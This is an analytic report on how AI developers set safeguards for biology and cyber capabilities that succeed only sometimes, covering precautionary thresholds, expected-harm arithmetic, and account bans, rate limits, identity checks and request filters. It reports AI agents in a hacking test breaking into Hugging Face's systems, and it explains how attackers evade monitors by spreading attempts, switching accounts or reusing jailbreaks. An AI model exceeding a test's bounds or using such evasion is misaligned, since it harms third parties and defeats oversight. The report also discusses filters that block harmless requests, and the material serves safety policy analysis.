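| Weapons questions answered better than experts | 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |

A score between 50% and 80% on a virology task meant the model needed more testing. Sonnet 4 scored in this range on both tasks, but Anthropic kept it at ASL-2, partly because it performed much worse than Opus 4 overall.

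Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the company had not yet determined whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3 safeguards. It applied them anyway because it had low confidence in the tests and expected capability to rise. This let it test and refine the safeguards before it was sure it needed them. Anthropic did not treat the participants' critical failures as a reason to wait.

The new safeguards included classifiers, programs that check requests and answers in real time and block a narrow class of weapons-related information. Anthropic also paid outsiders to find ways around them and used more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights. One control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, so a thief would need longer to copy them. The classifiers might occasionally block legitimate questions. Anthropic described the extra computing as moderate,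 and said it might remove or adjust the safeguards if it later found that Opus 4 had not crossed the threshold.

Outside researchers at Epoch AI thought the decision was largely justified, although their *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* concludes that existing tests showed such risks to be plausible but did not strongly show that amateurs could build a weapon. Anthropic at least had an uplift trial to consult. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), which compared seven companies in July 2025, lists one for Anthropic and none for the other six.

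The safeguards did not cover everyone who used the models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers did not run on Anthropic's human feedback platforms until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms and generated roughly 133 million exchanges. Anthropic found no evidence of misuse.

### ChatGPT agent

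OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and operate a computer for its user. The company treated the system as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had already outlined stronger safeguards, wider testing and extra security controls in June 2025, when its models were approaching the threshold, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

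The safeguards for ChatGPT agent included training it to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring conversations about biology and banning accounts that tried to misuse it. As with Opus 4, the main reason for the safeguards was low confidence that the system was below the threshold, at a time when OpenAI expected its models to cross it soon. These measures can also get in the way of students and researchers with legitimate questions.

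More than a year later, OpenAI still had not confirmed that its models cross the High threshold in biology. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) again applies the rating "precautionarily", and notes that laboratory uplift studies might eventually change it. Four tests informed that decision:

| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
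| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Finding errors in published protocols | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Finding errors in unpublished protocols | 36% | 48% | 63% |

OpenAI counts refusals as correct because a model that refuses may know the answer. This gives an upper limit on what Astra can do. Counting refusals this way decided the result of the tacit knowledge test. Astra answered fewer questions correctly than the threshold required, but OpenAI could not rule out that it knew the answers to enough of the questions it refused.

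### Astra

On August 7, 2026, after a few days of tests, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it was still developing. It paused internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated testing environments and limited network access. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including during training.

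At first, the safeguards mainly affected OpenAI's own research. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold on August 18. Monitoring used about 20% as much computing as the activity it covered. OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks, but that followed a separate incident in which AI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models.

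OpenAI took 25 days to settle the question. On September 1, it announced that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level. In one test, experts told Astra to attack a widely used browser but gave it no technical guidance. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a version that lacked some standard protections, and 12 hours later it had adapted the attack to the official release. In another test, Astra started with an ordinary user's account and gained full control of a hardened operating system in less than 12 hours.

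OpenAI did not report how many attempts these attacks took or how often they would work. Where it did give success rates, Astra often failed:

- Astra broke 10 of 22 targets modelled on software in OpenAI's internal systems, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, broke one.
- In Irregular's tests on real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, but none of its attacks on fully hardened targets succeeded.
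- Astra completed nine of Irregular's ten long attack scenarios at least once, but not on every attempt.

The Critical rating therefore seems to rest largely on attacks that Astra had carried out at least once. OpenAI gave Astra web access and up to 64 helper agents, whereas Irregular's tests had no public internet access. These different conditions may explain why Irregular's result on fully hardened targets looks inconsistent with a threshold that concerns "many hardened" systems.

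Before releasing Astra on September 3, OpenAI trained it to refuse harmful requests more often. In a set of cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI at first let only a small group of testers use Astra's most advanced cyber abilities, and planned to give defenders wider access later. A monitoring system also checks Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop them.

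OpenAI's safeguards may mistakenly slow, pause or stop ordinary users' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). ChatGPT users may be able to review a flagged action, but a flagged task run through OpenAI's programming interface stops. OpenAI expected more disruption at launch than it ultimately wants.

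OpenAI imposed restrictions in August because it was unsure whether Astra had the capability. Its tests were only a few days old, and Astra had improved sharply on earlier models. By September, OpenAI believed the capability was real. The restrictions had given it time to find out while limiting what could go wrong.

### Novel weapons

Anthropic has been less cautious about its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. In its August 2026 risk report, it concluded that its models could not yet replace the scarce experts needed to develop such weapons. It rated the risk as low, but with substantial uncertainty, according to a summary on the trading platform Webull.

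Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 came out after that report. In their system card, Anthropic held its judgement "with some uncertainty" and gave Fable 5.1 the same biological safeguards as Fable 5, so users faced no new restrictions from the decision. If a model crossed the threshold, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) calls for protections at least as strong as ASL-3 across a wider range of uses, which would probably affect more legitimate research.

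An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agrees that Mythos 5.1 is probably below the threshold but finds the evidence thin. Most of it came from experts who judged the model's strategic advice, ideas and technical guidance to be inadequate. There may have been fewer than ten experts, and only three assessed chemical weapons. The review also questions a test of RNA design that gave the model a million tokens, worth about $50. It estimates that the human participants had two to ten times as many resources, so the test may have understated what the model could do. Anthropic also did not disclose any independent check of its conclusion.

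Here, uncertainty did not lead to stronger safeguards. Under the rule it applied to Opus 4, Anthropic would have had to show that Mythos 5.1 was sufficiently far below the threshold, and three experts' opinions might not have been enough. But the difference in protection may be modest, because the models already had ASL-3 safeguards against help with known weapons.

Anthropic had also revised the threshold in May 2026 to more closely match the danger it was concerned about. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi objects that the new wording covers only a model's ability to substitute for scarce experts, not other ways it could help. The change makes reliability more important, because a model can help a team without being reliable enough to replace a specialist.

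### How a "cannot rule out" rule covers unreliable capabilities

A "cannot rule out" rule puts the burden of proof on the company. If a threshold requires significant help and a model helps only some of the time, people can argue indefinitely about whether the model has crossed the threshold. Under this rule, the company applies the safeguards while the argument continues. The rule could work even with a threshold that requires reliable results, if the company kept the safeguards until it had shown that the results were unreliable.

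Anthropic can no longer use its second virology task to rule out the need for ASL-3 once a model has a 50% chance of succeeding within five attempts. If every attempt has the same independent chance of success, a model reaches that level by succeeding on only 13% of attempts. At 28% per attempt, the chance within five attempts reaches 80%, which counts as evidence that the model has crossed the threshold. Opus 4's score of 72% would correspond to about 22% per attempt.

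Unreliable results also leave more uncertainty. Suppose a company considers a success rate of 30% dangerous, and its model succeeds in four of 20 attempts. The observed rate is 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 44%, so the company cannot rule out 30%. If the model had failed all 20 times, its true rate would probably be below 17%.

The rule still misses capabilities that work too rarely for the test to detect. A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts has only a 23% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, so it would usually fall well below Anthropic's 50% threshold, but it could still be useful to an attacker able to make a hundred attempts.

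Anthropic sometimes gives more weight to a model's average score than to its best attempts. On a set of creative biology questions, Opus 4 scored 0.45 on average and 0.81 when testers took the best of 30 answers to each question. Anthropic considered the average more meaningful because an attacker would have no way to check which answers were right. This is a sensible reason to discount an unreliable capability, provided the attacker cannot check.

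If a company must apply safeguards whenever it can't rule out a capability, those safeguards can stay in place for a long time. To remove them, the company needs a test that the model fails, and models keep becoming too capable for the existing tests. OpenAI is considering retiring two of its four biology tests for the High threshold because models may now be too good for the tests to be informative. Better evidence has to come from laboratory trials.

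### Why Anthropic abandoned fixed levels

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 partly because it could not rule out dangerous capabilities. Anthropic (2026) explains that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. The company called this a "zone of ambiguity". It could apply safeguards to its own models as a precaution, but its uncertainty gave it a weak case for asking governments or competitors to do the same.

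Automated AI research raised the same difficulty. Earlier that month, Anthropic had decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold at the time, which concerned replacing its entry-level researchers. Anthropic acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the judgement relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic decided not to rely on such judgements alone and published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, much as it would have had to if the model had crossed the threshold.

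The new policy still has capability thresholds, but it no longer matches each one to a numbered level of safeguards and instead asks developers to make a strong case for safety. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a report that judges the overall risk based on its models' capabilities, its safeguards and the ways people might cause harm. The company promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors do. Some stronger measures, such as security that could stop a powerful state from stealing a model, are now recommendations for the whole industry.

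Risk reports give Anthropic more room to take a low success rate into account. Under the old policy, a model was either far enough below the threshold or had to have the next level of safeguards. In a risk report, Anthropic can weigh how often a model works against how many people might misuse it and how much harm they could do. This is closer to how the danger arises, but also makes it easier for a company to argue that an unreliable capability needs no further safeguards.

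In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund worry most that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. They think this makes Anthropic more likely to release a model whose risks are too high, and that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. They also point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

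Anthropic replies that if one company paused, less careful competitors could take the lead and make the world less safe. Williams and Freund accept that this is a real problem. They had doubted that Anthropic would actually pause, and the old policy already contained an exception for cases where competitors lacked similar safeguards. The old policy also discouraged Anthropic from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive requirements. Williams and Freund eventually became more positive, mainly because risk reports reveal more about Anthropic's reasoning and also cover some models it uses only internally.

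The criticism that companies assess themselves remains harder to answer. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, the power to request outside reviews of risk reports. But an outside review can help only if the company acts on it. Thezvi complains that the August report nearly concedes several objections but leaves its conclusions unchanged.

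## What are the arguments for and against treating unreliable capabilities like reliable ones?

The case for applying the same safeguards is strong when one success could kill thousands of people, when attackers can easily keep trying, or when a developer cannot undo a release. It is weaker when each success does limited harm, when failures stop or expose the attacker, or when people can already get the same help elsewhere. Much of the disagreement arises because people picture different attackers and harms, and a simple calculation shows how much these differences matter.

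### Calculating expected harm

A model's success rate is only one of three numbers that determine how much harm to expect from its misuse:

Added expected harm = people who try × added chance of success per person × harm per success

"Added" means beyond what the same people could achieve without the model. The chance covers all the attempts a person makes, so a model that works in 1% of attempts can give a persistent user a much higher chance of succeeding at least once.

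Here are two invented cases:

| | Releasing a pathogen | Stealing from online accounts |
|---|---|---|
| People who try each year | 10 | 20,000 |
| Added chance of success per person | 1% | 50% |
| Harm per success | 10,000 deaths | $10,000 |
| Added expected harm per year | 1,000 deaths | $100 million |

The model in the first case nearly always fails, but it does far more expected harm than the second. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) equates 12,000 deaths with about $100 billion, or roughly $8.3 million per death. By that measure, the first model does 83 times as much expected harm as the second. The two would be equal only if the first helped about one attacker in 8,300. Yet about nine years in ten would pass without a successful attack, so the absence of attacks would be weak evidence that the first model is safe.

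The formula assumes that the model doesn't change how many people try or how much harm they do. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* drops that assumption by calculating the difference between total expected harm with and without AI. For example, if 100 people try without a model and 10% succeed, there are 10 successes. If the model attracts another 100 people and raises the success rate to 15%, there are 30 successes, three times as many, even though the success rate rose by only five percentage points.

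Righetti's own estimate for biological attacks resembles the first case. It assumes a future AI system that helps people plan attacks and raises the share of science and engineering graduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza from about 1% to 11%. Nearly nine in ten graduates would still fail, but without further safeguards, the estimated annual chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding about 12,000 expected deaths a year. Righetti concludes that this would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

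These numbers are very uncertain. Righetti's 90% range for total deaths with such a system is 1,200 to 305,000 a year. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work, and their median estimate was lower, with expected deaths rising from 2,000 to 8,000.

Cybercrime looks more like the second case. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* estimates that a publicly available model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview could add about $68 billion of harm a year. About 73% of this would come from low-skill, high-volume crime such as phishing. The paper stresses that its inputs are illustrative assumptions, so the total is much less informative than the large share from this kind of crime.

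### Why the average user is the wrong one to study

An average over users is accurate only if those users resemble real attackers. Suppose a model raises the chance of success by 30 percentage points for people with some laboratory training and does nothing for anyone else. If 1% of a trial's volunteers have that training but 10% of real attackers do, the average gain is 0.3 points in the trial and 3 points among real attackers, so the trial underestimates the expected harm tenfold.

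Persistent attackers cause a similar error. Suppose a model works in 1% of independent attempts, 95 attackers give up after one attempt, and five others try up to 200 times each. About one of the 95 will succeed, compared with about four of the five.

A better method is to calculate expected harm for each group separately and add it up. Righetti does this for about 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology, 20 million with science or engineering degrees, and 200 million others. Multiplying the rounded estimates suggests that, without AI help, the biologists make up about half of those who both could make a virus and would try, although they are less than 0.1% of the people considered. With AI help, the science and engineering graduates make up about 70%. A less capable group can therefore pose more risk than the most capable one, because a modest gain can matter more in a much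 larger group.

### Do failures protect the public?

As Irregular argues, a low success rate per attempt gives little protection when attackers lose little by failing and can choose how often to try. A low rate does protect the public if failures expose attackers to the police, injure them or make them give up.

Failed attacks can also hurt people. Suppose 5% of 1,000 attacks succeed and cost their victims $100,000 each, while the other 95% fail but cost $2,000 each to clean up. The successes cost $5 million and the failures another $1.9 million, so counting only the successes would leave out more than a quarter of the harm.

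Another argument for lighter safeguards is that wrong advice can make a novice less likely to succeed. If a model enables five attackers in a hundred to succeed but misleads three who would have succeeded without it, the number of successful attackers rises by only two. But a developer can't depend on such mistakes for long, since 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes seen in the Active Site trial.

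### Tests can miss a capability, and success rates can rise

Supporters of equal treatment also argue that a test shows only the minimum an AI system can do. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model this mathematically in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*. They place dangers on a scale of severity and use the highest level a test detects as the estimate of what the system can do.

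If the tests are equally sensitive across the scale, the chance of missing a system that has crossed a threshold is e^(−rd), where r is the sensitivity of the tests and d is how far the system is past the threshold. With a sensitivity of one, testers would miss a system 90% of the time at 0.1 units past the threshold, 37% of the time at one unit, and 5% at three. Testers therefore usually notice a crossing only after the system is well past the threshold. Doubling the sensitivity halves the distance needed for the same chance of detection.

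Bova and colleagues assume that a test can miss a danger but never raise a false alarm, so their estimate can only be too low. Real tests can also overstate the danger. For example, a high exam score can exaggerate what a novice could do in a laboratory. One of the Active Site trial's co-authors wrote in an article for METR that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real-world effects.

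Success rates can also rise faster than developers can respond. On AISI's simulated company network, models went from three successes in ten to nearly complete results in about three months. According to the article for METR, safeguards against biological misuse probably took months to develop, so a company that waits for a worrying trial result may have no safeguards ready. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) recommends building safety margins into thresholds because dangerous capabilities could appear unexpectedly.

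But a need to prepare early isn't always a reason to restrict users early. The article for METR separates when to start developing safeguards from when they must work reliably. A fast-rising success rate is a strong reason to start work, but whether to switch the safeguards on also depends on how much harm could occur before the next test. Switching them on early does let developers learn from customers and block fewer legitimate requests.

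### When a release can't be undone

A company that controls access to its model can correct some mistakes. The article for METR argues that a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely and the company can tighten its safeguards later. This argument doesn't hold if the company can't reverse the release, the stakes are too high, or the next trial is too far away.

Suppose a model adds 100 expected deaths a year. A company that discovers this after three months and restricts the model has allowed 25 expected deaths. If the company has instead published the weights and people use them for five years, the expected deaths rise to 500. An unreliable model may also become more reliable after release, as users train it further or build better tools around it.

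One reply is that many open models do nothing new. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that a model adds minimal risk if it only replicates cheap, widely available capabilities. But it also warns that comparing a model at release with what is already available does not settle how much harm could follow, partly because further training can weaken the model's protections. The reply is therefore stronger for an old capability that has stopped improving than for one that has just begun to work occasionally.

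### Why "any success" may not be a useful threshold

Critics of equal treatment can object that almost every useful model has some chance of helping an attacker, because a language model assigns at least a tiny probability to almost any text, including a working exploit. If any non-zero chance triggered full safeguards, even harmless models would need them.

Anthropic had a similar problem with the wording of its earlier threshold for novel weapons, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. The company said that, on a "very literal reading", "many models already" gave significant help to people working on such weapons. It thought this reading did not match the danger it wanted to prevent.

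*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* nevertheless defends "any success" as a threshold for a sufficiently hard test. It proposes stronger safeguards once a model completes AISI's entire 32-step attack at a rate statistically above zero, with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. No model released before 2026 had done this, so the rule would not have applied to every useful model. The paper also argues that this threshold would be harder to dispute than a specific rate such as 5%.

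The statistical condition protects less against lucky results than it seems to. The paper's method always gives a lower bound above zero after one success, so a single success would be enough to cross the threshold, and more attempts would make crossing it more likely. With ten attempts, a model with a 1% success rate would cross it about 10% of the time, and one with a 20% rate would cross it 89% of the time.

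In 2024, Righetti argued that dangerous-capability tests should be harder. It can be reassuring when a model fails an easy test, but people can still dispute whether a model that passes is dangerous. Companies then write a slightly harder test, and the argument starts again. Righetti wanted people to agree in advance on tests that could justify very costly measures.

In the proposed ideal trial, novices would try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish. Each would receive $50,000 and have perhaps three months in something like a garage laboratory. They would have to find a method, buy equipment, get past suppliers' checks and learn the manual skills themselves. Half would have AI help, and the rest could use only the internet.

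A low success rate in such a trial would be more worrying than a high score on an exam, because each successful participant would have completed the steps that usually stop people. But Righetti left open whether 5% or 50% of participants would have to succeed to justify drastic action. Such a trial is also slow, so a company that waits for the result before adding any safeguards accepts the risk in the meantime.

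### The burden on researchers and defenders

Full safeguards can make a model much less useful to the people best placed to prevent harm. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that blocked almost all biology queries and sent them to a less capable model. Anthropic knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but judged that misuse could be catastrophic and that waiting for more precise safeguards would delay the release by weeks or months.

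An update in August 2026 reduced these diversions by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Fable 5 still could not help with virology, toxicology or molecular design, so it remained unsuitable for professional biology and drug development. The improvement supports the argument that developers can reduce the burden over time, but the remaining restrictions show that some useful work is hard to distinguish from misuse. The case for accepting this burden was stronger for Fable 5 than for a model that only rarely helped, because Anthropic's assessments had found that Fable 5 could provide significant uplift.

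In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders can use the same skills to find flaws. CSIS argues that policy should avoid overly restricting AI systems with cyber skills and should help defenders use them before attackers do. After the July intrusion, Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours rather than days.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* acknowledges that its $68 billion estimate leaves out the benefits of defensive AI. If defensive AI prevented 75% of the added harm from high-volume crime, the total would fall to about $31 billion. Even if it prevented all of that harm, about $18 billion would remain from more sophisticated attacks. By these rough estimates, defensive benefits weaken the case for strict safeguards but don't remove it.

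Suppose a safeguard halves the harm in each of the two invented cases but takes an hour from each of a million legitimate users, time worth $60 million in total. For the model that works half the time, it would prevent $50 million of account theft, slightly less than the value of the lost time. For the model that works 1% of the time, it would prevent 500 expected deaths from the pathogen, worth about $4.2 billion at Righetti's rate. The safeguard would therefore be justified only for the less reliable model.

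### When other tools offer the same help

A developer may argue that it need not restrict a capability people can get elsewhere. This argument concerns marginal risk, the difference in risk from some baseline. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, considered marginal risk the better basis for thresholds when AI worsens an existing danger such as cyberattacks. But they wanted developers to state the increase in absolute terms. A rise from one success in a million to 50 in a million is fifty-fold, but it adds far less harm than a rise from 10% to 11% if the same number of people try and each success is equally harmful.

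They also noted that the right baseline is often unclear. If developers compare each new model only with the latest existing models, the total risk can grow without any one release looking dangerous. Suppose attackers start with a 1% chance of success and five successive models each add one percentage point. Attackers then have a 6% chance, even though each developer can say that its model added little.

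Some companies' frameworks let them weaken their safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones, according to GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls such comparisons a "slippery slope" when developers use them to justify releasing model weights. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) likewise warns of a "boiling frog" effect.

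Developers could avoid the problem by using a fixed baseline without modern AI. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers do not consistently specify whether their baselines are pre-AI or post-AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) compares AI-assisted attackers with attackers who use little or no AI.

Using a world without AI as the baseline shows how much AI has increased the danger, while using current models shows how much one developer's safeguards could reduce it. Restricting one model may accomplish little if attackers can switch to an equally good one. But two unreliable models with the same average success rate aren't necessarily interchangeable, because one may succeed on the steps where the other fails.

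### Capability thresholds or risk thresholds?

A risk threshold, unlike a capability threshold, sets the most risk that a developer or society will accept, based on both the likelihood and the severity of harm. Koessler and colleagues warn that thresholds that ignore likelihood can be too strict, and propose using risk estimates to help set capability thresholds. In *Risk Tiers*, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) favour setting several levels of expected harm and deciding in advance how to respond to each. This would allow lighter safeguards for an unreliable capability if its expected harm was low.

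The main objection to risk thresholds is that nobody can estimate the risk very precisely. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* modelled nine kinds of cyberattack and found that AI increased the risk in seven. Experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about chances of success. The paper therefore advises against basing decisions on its exact numbers yet.

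Risk is even harder to estimate in biology than in cybersecurity. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* points out that cyber estimates can draw on records of real attacks, but sophisticated biological attacks are too rare for this. It proposes a cyber threshold but concludes that the evidence can't yet support a numerical one for biology.

A rough calculation can show whether a test could confirm that a success rate is tolerably low. Suppose society would accept ten expected deaths a year in the pathogen case. With ten attackers a year and 10,000 deaths per success, the model could add no more than 0.01 percentage points to each attacker's chance of success. By the rule of three, ruling out a higher success rate would take about 30,000 trial participants with no successes. If there might be a hundred attackers, the trial would need about 300,000.

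If society would accept $10 million of added harm a year from account theft, the model could raise each attacker's chance of success by up to five percentage points without exceeding that limit. A trial with about 700 people in each group could usually detect a rise from 10% to 15%.

### Which arguments hold in which conditions

When a weapon could kill thousands of people, a low success rate only weakly supports lighter safeguards, because the highest acceptable rate may be too low for tests to measure. A stronger case would be evidence that the model does not help with a step that stops nearly all attackers, or that attackers would do just as well without the model. A success on a short exam question does not justify full safeguards, but a success on a task that includes the hard practical steps might.

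Attackers who target many poorly protected organisations can retry with so little effort that the success rate per attempt is a poor measure of the danger. But each success usually does limited harm, and defenders benefit from the same skills, so lighter safeguards can still be reasonable. That changes if the number of victims becomes very large or if one break-in could shut down hospitals or power supplies.

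Reliability matters more when an attacker has to break into one closely watched system and can't rehearse in private, because a failure may end the attack.

Publishing the weights strengthens the case for equal treatment, because users can improve the success rate and the developer can't restrict access afterwards. The main counterargument is that equivalent help is already freely available. To support this claim, a developer would need to compare what the same attackers can achieve with its model, with the models already available, and with both together.

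## Which safeguards work best against a capability that needs many attempts?

The best safeguards against an unreliable capability stop a person after a few failures, because a user has to fail many times before succeeding. Monitoring accounts and checking identities can do this. Filters that check one request at a time mainly increase the number of attempts needed, but they help much more if every blocked request could also get the user banned. These protections stop working once people can run the model on their own computers. Publishing the weights, or letting someone steal them, therefore removes more protection against an unreliable capability than against a reliable one.

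### How bans change the arithmetic

A ban ends a series of attempts, so the earlier formula for failures that end the series applies here. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the developer bans the user with probability d after each failed attempt, the user's overall chance of success is p/(p + (1 − p)d).

Suppose a monitor catches 5% of failed attempts, and each user keeps trying until they succeed or are caught. The monitor would stop about five in six people using a model that works 1% of the time, but only about one in twenty using a model that works half the time.

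Banned users may be able to open new accounts. The average number of bans per success is (1 − p)d/p, or about five for the first model and one-twentieth for the second. If replacing an account took two weeks, bans would delay success by an average of about ten weeks with the first model and less than a day with the second. Someone who could go through ten accounts would have an 84% chance of succeeding with the first model.

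Users may also spread out their attempts, which makes them harder to notice. If d fell to 0.5%, the chance of success with the first model would rise from 17% to 67%. When a model runs on a user's own computer, d is zero, and only time and money limit the number of attempts.

The formula assumes that d stays constant. But a monitor that considers an account's history should become more likely to flag an attempt after each failure, so an unreliable model could be even less useful to an attacker than the formula suggests.

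### Monitoring accounts

Some developers already watch for repeated attempts. OpenAI (2026) says in Astra's system card that it may act against accounts that repeatedly try to combine exploits or keep asking for practical help with dangerous biology. It can watch an account more closely, apply stricter settings, restrict some capabilities, or suspend or ban the user. For accounts that seem risky, Astra refuses a wider range of cyber requests, and the monitoring takes more of the user's activity into account. Repeated failures therefore make a user less likely to succeed over time, though a single odd request may have little effect on the user's access.

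Monitoring is hardest on legitimate users who make many requests. If a monitor wrongly stopped one harmless request in 1,000, a person who made 1,000 harmless requests would have a 63% chance of at least one interruption. Security researchers are especially likely to be interrupted because they make many attempts and their work resembles an attack. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" for this reason. It lets businesses that build on its models attach an identifier to each of their customers, so it can act against one person without cutting off the others.

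In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) propose measuring the effect of bans as lost time. Testers try to get a model's help with a set of harmful requests. When the developer would normally ban them, it lets them continue but adds time to their total, based on how long a separate team finds it takes to get a new account.

The developer then compares the total time an attacker would need with how long attackers are likely to persist. Suppose a novice needs 30 days of help from an unprotected model, and the safeguards add 60 days, for a total of 90. If half of all attackers would persist for 30 days but only a tenth for 90, the safeguards reduce the number who persist long enough by 80%.

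Clymer and colleagues describe this as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. They suggest making cautious assumptions, but warn that too much caution could produce false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily. The method is also hard to apply when a few requests are enough to cause serious harm, because the attacker may finish before the developer can respond.

### Limits on use

A usage limit caps the number of attempts. With 20 attempts a month, someone whose model works 1% of the time has an 18% chance of success in the first month, while someone whose model works half the time will almost certainly succeed. After a year, or 240 attempts, the first person's chance rises to 91%, so the limit mostly gives the developer time to notice and respond.

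OpenAI lists rate limits among the conditions it can vary from one user to another. This matters because a low limit for everyone would also hurt defenders, such as a company that needs many attempts to find flaws in its own software with an unreliable model. Limits should also count tokens or compute, not just requests, since one long attempt can achieve more than several short ones.

### Identity checks and trusted access

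Identity checks make bans harder to escape. In the earlier example, limiting a person to one account instead of ten lowers the chance of success with the 1% model from 84% to 17%. With the 50% model, one account is nearly always enough, so the checks add little protection. OpenAI suggests testing such checks by measuring how many accounts testers can create undetected with a given amount of effort.

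Developers can also use identity checks to give trusted people more access, as OpenAI does for verified cyber defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. In OpenAI's tests with standard access, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to demonstrate that a flaw was exploitable, compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue. For simulated attacks that test a system's defences, the completion rate rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. The standard safeguards therefore block a lot of legitimate work, but a developer can restore most of it for people it trusts.

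Safeguards also burden legitimate users. According to Axios, OpenAI acknowledges that limiting Astra's cyber abilities will prevent some agencies and businesses from fixing weaknesses. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program requires applicants to verify their identity, describe their security work and confirm that they meet certain security standards. It offers individual applicants only the Defense Access tier. Anthropic warns that even approved users may meet refusals for permitted work while it improves its filters.

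Trusted access also creates the risk that someone could take over a trusted user's account. OpenAI therefore requires individual members of Daybreak Blue to turn on stronger account security.

### Filters on single requests

A filter lowers the success rate of each attempt. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, and its predecessor refused 59%. If retries are independent, a persistent user would still succeed eventually, but would need about 12 times as many attempts as with no filter if the filter stops 91.5% of them, and 2.4 times as many if it stops 59%.

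Combining the filter with bans changes this. The table assumes that an attacker has one account and unlimited time, that the filter blocks 91.5% of attempts, and that 5% of unsuccessful attempts lead to a ban.

| Success rate per attempt without safeguards | Filter only | Bans only | Filter and bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Nearly 100% | 17% | 1.7% |
| 5% | Nearly 100% | 51% | 8% |
| 20% | Nearly 100% | 83% | 26% |
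| 50% | Nearly 100% | 95% | 47% |

Together, the two safeguards reduce the attacker's chance of success to less than 2% with the least reliable model, but only by about half with the most reliable one. These results are too optimistic if an attacker finds a technique that gets past the filter every time. OpenAI thinks some widely reusable jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind, and aims to make them slow and difficult to find.

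Filters and bans also work better when an attacker needs many answers. OpenAI worries less about a single biology answer slipping through, because it expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored help with several steps. SecureBio found that Astra's safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests they should have refused. If each refusal carried a 5% risk of a ban, a person would have an 80% chance of getting one answer before being banned, but only a 1.3% chance of getting twenty.

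The same test shows the burden on legitimate users. Astra refused 82.9% of the harmful requests, up from 66.2% for its predecessor, which cut the share that got through by about half. But it also blocked 4.7% of the harmless requests, up from 1%. If one biology request in 10,000 were harmful, Astra would block nearly 570 harmless requests for every harmful one it blocked. The real ratio could be quite different, because test requests may not resemble everyday ones.

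Developers can adjust how much a filter blocks. As a precaution, Anthropic's filters block some cyber requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls these requests a "safety margin" and made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A developer could use a smaller margin for a capability that rarely works and widen it as the success rate rises.

Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks also accounts for reliability. A technique scores lower for capability gain if only some of its outputs work and the attacker needs expertise to pick them out. But Anthropic can raise the overall rating if an unreliable technique produces even one very dangerous result, such as a previously unknown critical flaw in widely used software. This is a reasonable compromise, because an attacker's ability to recognise a success matters less once the result is known to work.

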